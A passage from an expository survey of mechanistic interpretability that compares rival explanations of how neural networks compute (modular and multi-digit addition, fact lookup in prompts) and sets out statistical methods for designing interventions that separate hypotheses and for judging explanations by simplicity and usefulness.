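The coset account's zero does not show that it is false. The account leaves several things unspecified, such as how large the neurons' totals are when the product is outside the set, and the proof has to assume the worst about each. Wu and colleagues also had to turn their rivals' informal description into a proof, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. The representation account gave them even less detail, since it does not specify how the neurons would multiply matrices.

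They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold. The results went in the same direction as before, so the original successes were only weak evidence for the coset account, although a failure would have been strong evidence against it.

This dispute is closer to being resolved than the one about modular addition, because a more detailed account predicts what both sides observed and supports guarantees that the coset account could not. The more detailed account still covers only about half of the networks.

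### Addition in language models

The third dispute is about models that learned to add from text. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In this view, many neurons each respond to some pattern in the inputs and make the answers that fit it more likely, and no single procedure computes the sum. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) argue that language models add using trigonometry. In their account, the model represents numbers as points on a helix, a circle stretched along a line, and combines them much as the Clock does.

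The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. The helix account describes how the model represents numbers, while the heuristics account describes what its neurons do with them. The modular addition networks show how both can be true. A neuron with a period of 10 that responds most strongly when the sum ends in 4 follows a wave, as in the trigonometric account. It also acts as a rule of thumb that favours the answers 4, 14, 24 and so on. Enough such neurons with different periods would pick out one answer, and one could call them either a bag of heuristics or an approximate Clock.

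The two explanations do conflict over whether the model forms a record of the whole sum that later steps read. If it does, copying that record from one problem into another should make the model output the copied sum, whichever two numbers produced it. If the model uses only separate heuristics, copying the activations of a few neurons should change some properties of the answer, such as its last digit, but leave others, such as its rough size, the same. Both sides would need to run this test on the same model and the same problems, because changing the attention was enough to change the algorithm in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

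Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied harder sums in *The Shape of Addition*. They gave Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba, 10,000 problems, each a sum of three 10-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so for each digit it has to anticipate the carry from columns it has not yet written. Wen and colleagues suggest that it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down.

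For example, in 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds digit is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of the full answer, 651.

If the estimate is slightly noisy, the model should make most of its mistakes when the potential is close to a whole number. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a potential of 0.98 will be estimated at 1 or more about a third of the time, while a potential of 0.5 practically never will. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in the model's errors. Activity in the model's last layer also shifted gradually as the potential rose, and the wrong answers tended to lie between the clusters for neighbouring digits.

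This idea of carrying differs from the yes-or-no variable that researchers sought in Llama, where the apparent success turned out to be spurious. It doesn't decide between the trigonometric and heuristic explanations. Most of the evidence comes from the last layer, where the digit is already largely determined, and from small models trained to read variables from the network's activity. This evidence therefore reveals more about what information is present than about how the model computed it.

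A simple heuristic would also produce errors near whole numbers. If the model used only the next column, it would make mistakes when a carry from further away changed the result, which happens only when the potential is close to a whole number.

Two kinds of problem would distinguish this heuristic from a noisy estimate of the carry potential. In the first, the next column adds up to 10 and the column after it to 2. In the second, they add up to 9 and 12. If all the later columns are zero, the carry potential is 1.02 and the correct carry is 1 in both cases. A model with a noisy estimate should make mistakes equally often on both, while a model that uses only the next column should get the first kind right and the second wrong.

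## Designing inputs and interventions that separate hypotheses

The two kinds of addition problem just described can separate a noisy estimate of the carry from a simple shortcut, but a random sample of problems would contain few of either kind. Statisticians and psychologists have worked out how to find such tests, how many to run, and how to check that the comparison would lead to the right hypothesis if one of the rivals were true.

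### What each hypothesis must fix in advance

A result can only count against a hypothesis that predicted something else beforehand. Each rival therefore has to specify:

1. its algorithm, in enough detail to compute the output after any planned swap
2. the sites of its variables, including the alignment map if it uses one
3. its domain, meaning the inputs and interventions it claims to cover.

The intervention sites usually come from a search. The researcher should run the search on one set of base and source inputs, then test the same sites, unchanged, on another set.

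*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure error. Researchers could still choose these to favour the explanation they prefer, but readers could see what they chose.

It also helps to know how often the network departs from its algorithm, whichever algorithm that is. Researchers can estimate this rate from tests where the rival hypotheses make the same prediction. If both predict "true" on 1,000 tests and the network outputs "false" on 50, it departs from its algorithm about 5% of the time.

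### Choosing tests by expected information

Once every hypothesis makes definite predictions, a researcher can calculate what each possible test is worth before running any of them. Let M be the true hypothesis, which is unknown, and p(m) the probability that the researcher currently gives to hypothesis m. The entropy

H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

measures the uncertainty. It is 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses and 0 when one of them is certain. If Y is the result of test d, the value of the test is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the result:

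I(M; Y | d) = H(M) − H(M | Y, d).

The last term is the entropy that will remain after the test, averaged over its possible results.

Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally likely, the output is either true or false, and the network departs from its algorithm on 5% of tests. If A and B predict the same output, the result leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the test provides no information. If they predict different outputs, the probability of the one that matches the result rises to 95%. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, so the test provides 0.71 bits of information.

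Suppose three rival explanations are equally likely and the network always follows its algorithm exactly. A test that separates A from the other two gives an expected 0.92 bits of information. A test on which all three predict different outputs gives 1.58 bits, enough to identify the correct explanation in one test.

Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung (2009), in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, turned this measure into a procedure. The computer finds the most informative test, the experimenter runs it, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities, and the computer looks for the best next test given the new probabilities. They tried it on an old dispute about forgetting, in which three formulas compete to give the probability p of recalling a word after t seconds:

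power: p = a(t + 1)^(−b)

exponential: p = ae^(−bt)

hyperbolic: p = a / (1 + bt)

Earlier experimenters had tested more people and more delays without a decisive result. Cavagnaro and colleagues instead used the procedure to select the delays. They ran four experiments, each with five people tested one after another. Each person studied lists of six words, read other words aloud during a delay and then tried to recall the list. The procedure selected three delays between 1 and 40 seconds for each person, based on the results of the people tested before them. In two of the experiments, the first person's delays were 1, 7 and 12 seconds, where the power formula predicted a much steeper fall in recall than the other formulas did. The second person's delays were 1, 11 and 36 seconds in one of these experiments and 1, 9 and 35 seconds in the other.

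| Experiment | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.093 | 0.525 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.343 | 0.507 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

These final probabilities favour the power formula in experiments 2 and 4, but the other two experiments ruled nothing out. People differed a lot in how much they remembered, and the procedure used one person's results to choose the next person's delays. A trained network avoids this problem because it can be tested any number of times without changing.

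The procedure compares only the hypotheses on its list, so its results can strongly favor the best of several wrong ones. The researcher should therefore check that the winner matches the network about as often as the error rate implies. With a 5% error rate, the correct hypothesis should match on about 95% of the discriminating tests, so if A matches on 60% and B on 40%, neither explains the network.

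Computing an experimental design seems to separate rival models better than relying on expert intuition. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* describes a 2018 study by Stefano Balietti and colleagues, who asked experts in economics and behavioural science to set two features of an economic game so that the predictions of rival models of the players would differ as much as possible. The experts' design was less informative than the computed one and cost more.

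### How many tests it takes

Suppose A and B disagree on 1% of inputs, and the network runs A but its output differs from A's 5% of the time. There are again only two possible outputs, so whenever the network's output differs from A's on an input where A and B disagree, it matches B's.

On a discriminating input, a result that matches A multiplies the odds in A's favour by 0.95/0.05 = 19. A result that matches B divides them by 19. In natural logarithms, the average gain per discriminating input is

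0.95 × ln 19 − 0.05 × ln 19 = 2.65.

Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to log odds of ln 100 = 4.61. Each discriminating input adds 2.65 on average, so reaching those odds takes 4.61/2.65 = 1.74 discriminating inputs in expectation, which means two for a researcher who chooses them. Only one in a hundred randomly drawn inputs discriminates, so drawing at random takes about 174.

With two chosen inputs, there is a 90% chance that the network matches A on both, which makes the odds 361 to 1 in favor of A. With 174 random inputs, there is a 17% chance that none of them distinguishes A from B, and the experiment then provides no evidence either way. The overall scores would hardly help, since A would match the network on 95% of random inputs and B on 94.1%.

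This calculation assumes the network's departures are independent, which they may not be. If the network always goes wrong on a certain kind of input, 20 tests of that kind provide little more evidence than one, so it is safer to use a few dozen discriminating inputs of different kinds.

The tests should also be balanced between the possible outputs. In the table of XOR swaps, algorithms A and B disagree on six of the 16 pairs, and A predicts 1 on four of those. A damaged network that outputs 1 after any swap would match A on four of the six and B on two. If the researcher uses two pairs where A predicts 1 and two where B does, the damaged network would match both algorithms equally often.

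### Refitting a flexible rival

A hypothesis with adjustable parts can often be changed to fit a result that seemed to refute it. Suppose hypothesis A is that y = x² for x between −1 and 1, and hypothesis B is that y follows some straight line. Early data near x = 0 suggest the line y = 0, which differs most from A at x = −1 and x = 1, so these seem the best places to test. If y is 1 at both, these two results alone would not rule out B, because the line y = 1 passes through both points.

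Choosing tests where the current fits differ most was the first method that statisticians proposed, in 1965. Ten years later, Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov introduced T-optimality, which allows for the refitting. Mogalle, Seufert and colleagues (2022), in *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization*, give the definition. Fix A, let wᵢ be the share of the tests that the researcher runs at point xᵢ, and calculate

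T = min Σ wᵢ [A(xᵢ) − B(xᵢ)]²,

where the minimum is over all settings of B's parameters. The best design is the one with the largest T, so it leaves the largest disagreement after B has done its best to fit.

| Where the tests are | Best line for B | T |
|---|---|---|
| Half at −1, half at 1 | y = 1 | 0 |
| A third each at −1, 0 and 1 | y = 2/3 | 0.22 |
| A quarter at −1, half at 0, a quarter at 1 | y = 1/2 | 0.25 |

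The last of these is T-optimal and uses three points for a rival with two parameters. Mogalle and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, one more point than the rival has parameters is always enough.

Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, show the benefit in a simulation with 48 noisy observations of a cubic curve, where the rival model was a straight line. With the strongest cubic term they tried, a T-optimal design detected the curve 90% of the time, compared with 64% for evenly spaced points. With the weakest, the rates were 10% and 9%, so a good design helps little when the difference is small and data are scarce.

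T-optimality assumes A is true, so a fair comparison requires repeating the calculation with B fixed and A refitted. For yes-or-no outputs, a later version replaces the squared difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

In a mechanistic explanation, the adjustable part is usually the alignment map. If a researcher fitted B's map only on swaps where A and B agree, B may fail on discriminating swaps only because the fitting data didn't favor a better map. The researcher should refit the map with half of the discriminating swaps included, score it on the other half, and do the same for A. But if the map is unrestricted, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that B can fit any set of swaps perfectly. T is then zero whatever the researcher tests, so the researcher has to limit the map before choosing tests.

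### Building inputs that divide the rivals

When the algorithms are short, a researcher can easily find discriminating inputs by running both algorithms on many candidates and keeping those on which they disagree. If they disagree on 1% of 20,000 candidates, the network has to process only about 200 inputs.

For larger models, the researcher can construct the inputs. *Controversial stimuli* (Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, 2020) does this to compare neural networks as models of human vision. Most networks label ordinary pictures as people do, so such pictures cannot show which network is most like a person. Golan and colleagues adjusted the pixels of images until two networks confidently gave them different labels, such as 3 and 7. People then judged how likely each digit or object was to be present. Networks that learn what images in general look like predicted these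 judgements better than networks that learn only to assign labels, but no network fully explained them.

Maximum differentiation competition, an older method described in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, compares two models that output a quantity, such as perceived brightness. It changes a stimulus to maximize or minimize one model's response while holding the other's constant, then repeats this with the models swapped.

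Sometimes the researcher only has to make a familiar task harder. Transformers can learn to do regression from examples in their prompt. They receive several pairs of x and y and have to predict y for a new x. If the rule is y = wx and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), almost any sensible method finds that w is 2. Noise separates the methods. Least squares estimates w as Σxy/Σx², while ridge regression, which pulls the estimate towards zero, uses Σxy/(Σx² + λ). The best λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of w across tasks. Without noise, λ is zero and the two methods are identical. If the two variances are equal, λ is 1, and the noisy examples (1, 2.6) and (2, 3.8) give

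least squares: 10.2/5 = 2.04

ridge: 10.2/6 = 1.70.

For a new x of 10, the predictions are 20.4 and 17.

Other methods can be told apart by giving them too few examples to determine a single answer. Suppose y is a weighted sum of two inputs, and the only example has inputs of 1 and 1 and a y of 2. A method that prefers small weights chooses weights of 1 and 1, while a method that uses as few inputs as possible might choose 2 and 0. For new inputs of 1 and 0, the first method predicts 1 and the second predicts 2. A second noise-free example with inputs in a different ratio would determine both weights, and the methods would then agree.

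In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2022) compared trained transformers with gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares. The closest match changed with the depth of the transformer and the noise in the data. These matches are evidence only about the transformers' outputs. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights and runs until it stops improving gives the same answer as the least-squares solution with the smallest weights, so no set of examples can separate those two. A researcher would have to look inside the network for the intermediate estimates that gradient descent produces.

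### A swap with four possible results

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed swaps to separate three accounts of how language models look up facts in a prompt. The base prompt was like this:

"Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

The source prompt was like this:

"Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

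Researchers copied the activity at the last position of the source prompt into the base run, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The rival explanations predict different output words after this change.

| Account | What the copied activity carries | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second clause | jam |
| Lexical | the name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
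| (No effect) | nothing relevant | tea |

If the researchers had used the same list in both prompts, all three accounts would have predicted "ale" for a question about Ann, so the swap could not have distinguished between them.

Much of the evidence for the prevailing view, that models use position, came from lists of two or three clauses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20. They independently varied which clause each of the three accounts predicted, which gave 20³ = 8,000 combinations, and ran 150 swaps for each. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others came from clauses near the predicted one.

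A model combining a blurred position signal with sharp signals for the other two mechanisms matched Gemma's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all the clauses as equally likely. So no single one of the three accounts was right. The mixture also depended on which item the question asked about. In clauses with three items, removing the lexical signal from the combined model lowered its similarity from 0.95 to 0.94 for questions about the first item, and from 0.94 to 0.75 for questions about the last.

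In the first set of swaps, "pie" was the correct answer to the source prompt, so the copied activity might have contained the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made new source prompts whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the base prompt, so a pointer to it would have nothing to point to. Copying activity from the same layer as before did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it from the next layer did. The earlier layer therefore held a pointer, and the model could output a word from outside the base prompt once it had the answer itself.

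### Intervening on two variables at once

Independent variation of several factors is called a factorial design, and it also works for disabling components. Suppose two components, A and B, both seem to contribute to an answer. Disabling each one separately and then both together gives four conditions, counting the intact network. As with reaction times, the useful quantity is an interaction contrast:

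contrast = both disabled − only A disabled − only B disabled + neither disabled.

| How A and B work | Neither disabled | Only A | Only B | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Each adds half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If either of two components is enough on its own, disabling them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. This happened with the three edges in GPT-2, where the contrast for each pair is about −0.68.

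The contrast depends on whether the researcher records scores or only accuracy, and scores are safer. Suppose A and B each add 5 points to the score of the right answer, and the network gives that answer when its score is at least 4. The scores in the four conditions are 10, 5, 5 and 0, so the contrast is zero. But the network answers correctly in the first three conditions and incorrectly in the last, so accuracy alone gives a contrast of −1, and the researcher might conclude that the network has two separate routes.

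The same design works with swaps, where each variable keeps its base value or takes a value from a source. It requires selective influence, meaning that swapping one variable must not change the other. Researchers can check this directly in a network by reading the second site after changing the first. If the second site lies downstream of the first, they can hold it at its base value.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves, for a tiny network, that adding interventions can restore identifiability. The network's input X is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B each copy X, and the output is A OR B. Each of the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} still gives the right output when every node outside it is set to zero. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, and no preference that treats the two nodes alike can break it.

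If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. Circuit {B} doesn't include A, so it wrongly predicts that the output stays 0. Setting B to 1 refutes {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. Setting A to 1 is the same as copying its activity from a run where X is 1, so ordinary interchange interventions are enough.

In this example, the right interventions were obvious from the wiring. In a large network, which routes are redundant may depend on the input, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding interventions that separate them as an open problem. No swap can rule out either of the two XOR algorithms in the network with P, Q and R, because each correctly describes part of that network.

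### Calibrating the comparison

Even a well-designed comparison can be biased, because one hypothesis may have more variables or a more flexible map and so fit better whether or not it is true. Running the whole comparison on systems where the correct hypothesis is known tests for this bias.

Psychologists do this with simulated data. Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap*, proposed a method with five steps:

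1. Resample the real data and fit both models to the sample.
2. Use each fitted model to generate an artificial data set.
3. Fit both models to both artificial data sets.
4. For each data set, record how much better A fits than B.
5. Repeat this many times, to get one distribution of differences for when A is true and another for when B is true.

If the two distributions overlap a lot, the experiment cannot separate the models. If they don't overlap but are not centred around zero, it can separate them, but the better-fitting model is not always the right one.

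For example, suppose A's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) exceeds B's by an average of 0.06 in networks that run A and 0.02 in networks that run B, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each case. In the network under study, A's score is 0.03 higher. That difference is one standard deviation from the average for B and three from the average for A. If the differences are normally distributed, the result favours B by about 55 to 1, even though A has the higher score.

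The bootstrap uses parameter values that fit the data at hand. *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data* (Navarro, Pitt and Myung, 2004) introduced a related method called landscaping, in which the researcher generates data from across one model's whole range of parameters and plots how well both models fit each data set. The plot can show, before an experiment is run, whether the experiment is likely to separate the models. *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method* (Schultheis and Naidu, 2014) extended the bootstrap approach to more than two models.

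For mechanistic explanations, the equivalent of an artificial data set is a network whose algorithm is known. David Lindner and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on a trained network. For InterpBench, Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers to respond to interchange interventions as a chosen algorithm would, and not to use components outside the intended circuit. The weights of these transformers look more like those of ordinary networks, though an ordinary network may still be messier.

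The comparison has to cover every step, including the search for sites. Sutter and colleagues in effect ran this kind of calibration with the And-Or algorithms, and found that a search with linear maps could pick the right algorithm while one with non-linear maps could not. The number of networks also matters, because a comparison that picks the right algorithm in all of 20 networks could still have a true error rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

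Networks that run neither algorithm are also useful as controls. In one experiment from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, small classifiers used the activity in each layer of BERT to predict whether a film review was positive. They did much better than guessing in every layer, but they did nearly as well on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The difference was not statistically significant in any layer.

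Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, show how a test can look decisive when it is not. They asked language models to predict the outputs of small networks from a list of each network's weights. A language model could do this by carrying out the network's calculation or by recognising statistical regularities that go with certain outputs. To separate these explanations, Kumar and Najan reordered the columns of each network's last layer. This changes the outputs but preserves statistics such as the size and spread of each layer's weights, so a language model that relies on those statistics should repeat its old answers.

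A model served under the name GPT-6.1 Sol got every answer right, before and after the rewiring. Simple predictors that used only the unchanged statistics did no better than chance on the original networks, so there was no sign that recognition could have produced the right answers even before the rewiring. The model's success after the rewiring seems to refute recognition, but recognition was not a credible rival explanation to begin with.

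Kumar and Najan then built networks with a planted shortcut that gives the right answer 94.8% of the time without the full calculation. On inputs where the rewiring changed the answer, the shortcut gave the new answer 5.7% of the time and the full calculation always did, so the test could now distinguish them. An open model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave the new answer on 90.6% of these inputs and the old one on 1.0%, so it was not using the shortcut.

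Kumar and Najan's first attempt at this calibration had failed because they chose the pass mark badly. They required the shortcut to give the old answer more often than the new one by a margin of at least 0.90, and the margin was 0.872. Since the shortcut always repeats its old answers, passing required it to be right about 95% of the time on the original networks. They then wrote a new criterion and tested it on new networks, rather than adjusting the mark to fit those results.

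### Unusual inputs and changes of algorithm

All of these tests are open to the objection that discriminating inputs are unusual. Such an input may lie outside the explanation's domain or cause the network to switch to an algorithm it doesn't normally use. The network's response would then be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary inputs.

The first half of the objection is the reason for fixing the domain in advance. A hypothesis that fails on an input inside its stated domain has evidence against it. But if the only inputs that separate the rivals lie outside that domain, the rivals predict the same outputs for everything they are both meant to explain, and testing them on those inputs is instead a test of how the network generalises.

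Researchers can also check whether the network still behaves normally on such inputs by pairing each discriminating test with a control that is just as unusual but for which the rival explanations make the same prediction. In the addition example, the shortcut gives the wrong carry when the next column adds up to 9 and the column after it to 12. If the next column adds up to 8 instead, the carry is 0 under both explanations. If the model often fails on these controls too, it does poorly on this type of problem in general, and its errors on the discriminating problems are weak evidence for the shortcut.

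Interventions can also avoid this problem, because two ordinary inputs can form a pair that separates the hypotheses. Both of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' prompts are simple lists that the model handles easily, and only the combination is new. The patched activity may still be unlike anything the network produces on its own, which is how spurious pathways arise. Swaps for which the rival hypotheses predict the same answer are a useful control here too. If the network often gives a different answer on those swaps, the patching itself is probably disrupting it.

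The possibility that the network switches algorithms between inputs is harder to rule out, and is best treated as a further hypothesis. Two well-chosen inputs can favour A over B by 361 to 1, but they cannot distinguish "A everywhere" from "A on inputs like these and B elsewhere". That requires swaps for which A and B predict different results, drawn from every part of the domain. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a change of this kind when they put filler sentences between the clauses. The balance between the mechanisms stayed much the same at first, but as the filler grew towards 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one gained some influence. Testing only short prompts would therefore have given the wrong balance for long ones.

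## Choosing between explanations that pass the same tests

Sometimes no available test can tell two explanations apart. They may agree on every swap that researchers can make, or researchers may never have come across the inputs that would separate them. Anyone who still prefers one explanation needs another reason, usually that it is simpler or more useful. It may also be that the two explanations don't conflict.

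### Counting parts and counting bits

Interpretability researchers often measure an explanation's simplicity by its sparsity, or how few parts it uses. Méloux and colleagues define a circuit's sparsity as the share of the network's components that it leaves out. Another measure is description length, the number of bits needed to send the explanation to someone else.

The two measures can disagree. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, put the length of one such description at roughly

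L × (B + log₂ D) bits.

L is the number of active entries, B is the number of bits used to record each one's strength, and D is the size of the dictionary. The log₂ D term is the number of bits needed to identify an active entry. The paper compares three ways to describe a layer of GPT-2, with B set to 7.

| Description | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's 768 activations | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
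| An existing autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The last description is as sparse as possible, but it is longer than the autoencoder's because naming one entry in such a dictionary takes about 1,999 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give its length as 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them. The autoencoder's description is the shortest either way.) The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, because the autoencoder reproduces the activity only approximately.

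A dictionary can also become sparser by adding entries for combinations. Suppose two properties are each present half the time, independently. With one entry per property, one entry is active on average. With separate entries for "first only", "second only" and "both", the average falls to 0.75. But if we encode each entry separately, the description takes 2.43 bits instead of 2. If each property is still present half the time but both are present together 45% of the time, the three-entry dictionary is better on both measures, with 0.55 active entries and 1.57 bits.

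Even this ranking depends on encoding the entries separately. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four situations, so they have equal lengths under a code that describes all the entries together. Ayonrinde and colleagues encode entries separately so that people can understand each one on its own. This requirement is reasonable, but it comes from readers' needs, and the shortest possible code would not have to meet it.

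### The language of description

The choice of language can also reverse the ranking of two algorithms. Algorithm A for XOR is (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), and Algorithm B is (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b).

| Operations in the language | Steps in A | Steps in B |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 4 | 5 |
| OR, AND-NOT (as a single step) | 4 | 3 |

In the second language, each of B's variables takes one step, but "a AND b" takes two, because we have to write it as a AND-NOT (a AND-NOT b).

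In the standard theory of algorithmic simplicity, each additional bit halves a program's probability. If we count only the bits that name each operation, the first language makes A three times as probable as B, and the second makes B twice as probable as A. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) calls this dependence on the choice of language the theory's main limitation, since someone could choose a language to fit any measure of simplicity on finite data. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little for long programs, but the algorithms in mechanistic explanations are often only a few steps long.

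One natural way to measure simplicity is by the network's own operations. By this measure, the Pizza algorithm for modular addition may be simpler than the Clock, even though its score has two factors and the Clock's has one. Networks can easily compute averages and absolute values, but multiplication is awkward for them outside attention.

This still leaves open whether the description should cover the activity, the weights that matter on a given input, or the whole computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method that shortens the description of the weights, but acknowledges that this is only a proxy for shortening the description of the computation. There is no general measure of how simple a piece of a network's computation is. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of representation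 that researchers expect to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. Compression then guarantees more concise explanations, but only if the code always gives shorter descriptions to representations that are easier to interpret.

### Doubts about parsimony

In their exhaustive searches, Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation. They also ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node.

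Preferring the simplest explanation can mislead researchers as well as fail to break a tie. In the tiny network with two nodes that are each sufficient, each of the smallest circuits leaves out a node that matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons for a tie. If many hypotheses fit because they are so flexible, it is sensible to allow only simple ones. If the network really has several sufficient routes, researchers need to intervene in more ways.

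Townsend raised similar doubts in 1990 about psychologists' claim that serial search is the more parsimonious explanation of rising reaction times, arguing that parsimony is hard to measure and "often found in the eye of the theorist". His example was practice, which can make people's performance look more like parallel processing with unlimited capacity. Practice would only have to increase the capacity of a limited-capacity parallel system, whereas it would have to replace a serial system with a different kind of system. The parallel account is then arguably simpler, although Townsend notes that others had proposed a detailed model to the contrary. Which account is simpler may therefore depend on whether it has to explain one experiment or the whole course of learning.

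Townsend objected to calling the process serial as a harmless convention, because a convention soon becomes an accepted fact if nobody contests it, and later researchers build on it. He also thought that any question that affects how psychologists interpret their data is important enough to test. A convention could become an accepted fact in interpretability too, if a researcher reports the smallest circuit for convenience and others start to call it *the* circuit.

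### The case for compression

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, count simplicity among the most important virtues of an explanation. Their example is the complete record of a network's calculations on an input, which is causal, testable and perfectly accurate but compresses nothing. Without some preference for simplicity, researchers would have little reason to choose a short algorithm over this record. The argument seems right, so researchers cannot abandon simplicity as a criterion just because it is hard to define.

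Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between parsimony (the number of entities in an explanation), conciseness (its length in bits), and complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates it). They accept that the three may rank explanations differently and that the right measure for interpretability is an open question. They consider parsimony the weakest because it counts a very complicated entity and a very simple one equally.

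They also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that no small change to the explanation increases

log(accuracy) − complexity.

Accuracy here is the probability the explanation assigns to the observed data. Suppose an explanation fails a test, and someone adds an exception to account for the result that takes 20 bits to state. With base-2 logarithms, the exception is worth adding only if it makes the data more than 2^20 (about a million) times as probable.

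If we count the alignment map as part of the explanation, description length also penalises the unrestricted maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Such a map has to encode the right response to each combination of base and source. In hierarchical equality with three kinds of object, that could take 6,561 yes-or-no entries, at one bit each, for swaps of a single variable. A rotation of 16 neurons has 120 adjustable angles, or 960 bits at 8 bits per angle, however many inputs there are. But description length would not expose the spurious carry variable in Llama, because a map that uses the carry to change the answer by 7 takes no more bits to describe than one that uses it to change the answer by 10.

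One experiment gives some support for compression. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest had dictionary entries that looked like whole digits, and the densest had entries that looked like small fragments. The entries that gave the shortest description looked like pen strokes, which can combine into many digits. However, the experiment used only one simple set of images, and the researchers judged the entries by eye.

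One could also argue that training favours simple mechanisms. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* reports that keeping a network's weights small, a common practice in training, strongly favours algorithmic simplicity. If so, the explanation that needs smaller weights may be more probable, even if its description is longer. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) urges caution about a related argument, that a simpler model will do better on new data. Classical theory proves such a link for the simplicity of a class of models, but there is no such proof for an individual model.

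### Explanations that only have to be useful

On a pragmatic view, researchers do not need a unique explanation, only one that predicts what the network does and lets them control it. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues took this position when they defended distributed alignment search against the charge that it produces interpretability illusions. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the field to judge its work by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others recommended in 2025 that researchers choose measurable proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal.

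We can try this view on a variation of the network with two sufficient nodes. The inputs are X and Z, and the network computes

M = X

R = X AND Z

output = M OR R.

Suppose Z has been 0 in every input so far, and engineers want to ensure the network never outputs 1. One explanation is that M alone carries X to the output, which suggests setting M to 0. Another adds R as a reserve, which suggests setting both M and R to 0. The explanations agree on every past input, and on every interchange intervention between past inputs because R was 0 in all of them.

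| Edit | X = 0, Z = 0 | X = 1, Z = 0 | X = 1, Z = 1 (not yet seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set M to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set M and R to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both edits work perfectly on the past data, so the explanations get the same usefulness score on those data. Choosing the simpler explanation means choosing the first, but its edit fails when both inputs are 1. The engineers could have discovered R's influence by setting it to 1 by hand, and in a network this small they could have read the wiring. In a large network, they would first have to suspect that R mattered.

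Joshi and colleagues make the same objection more generally. They argue that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would do equally well on the proxy but fail at the real goal. As an example, they cite the failure of classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features when the data changed.

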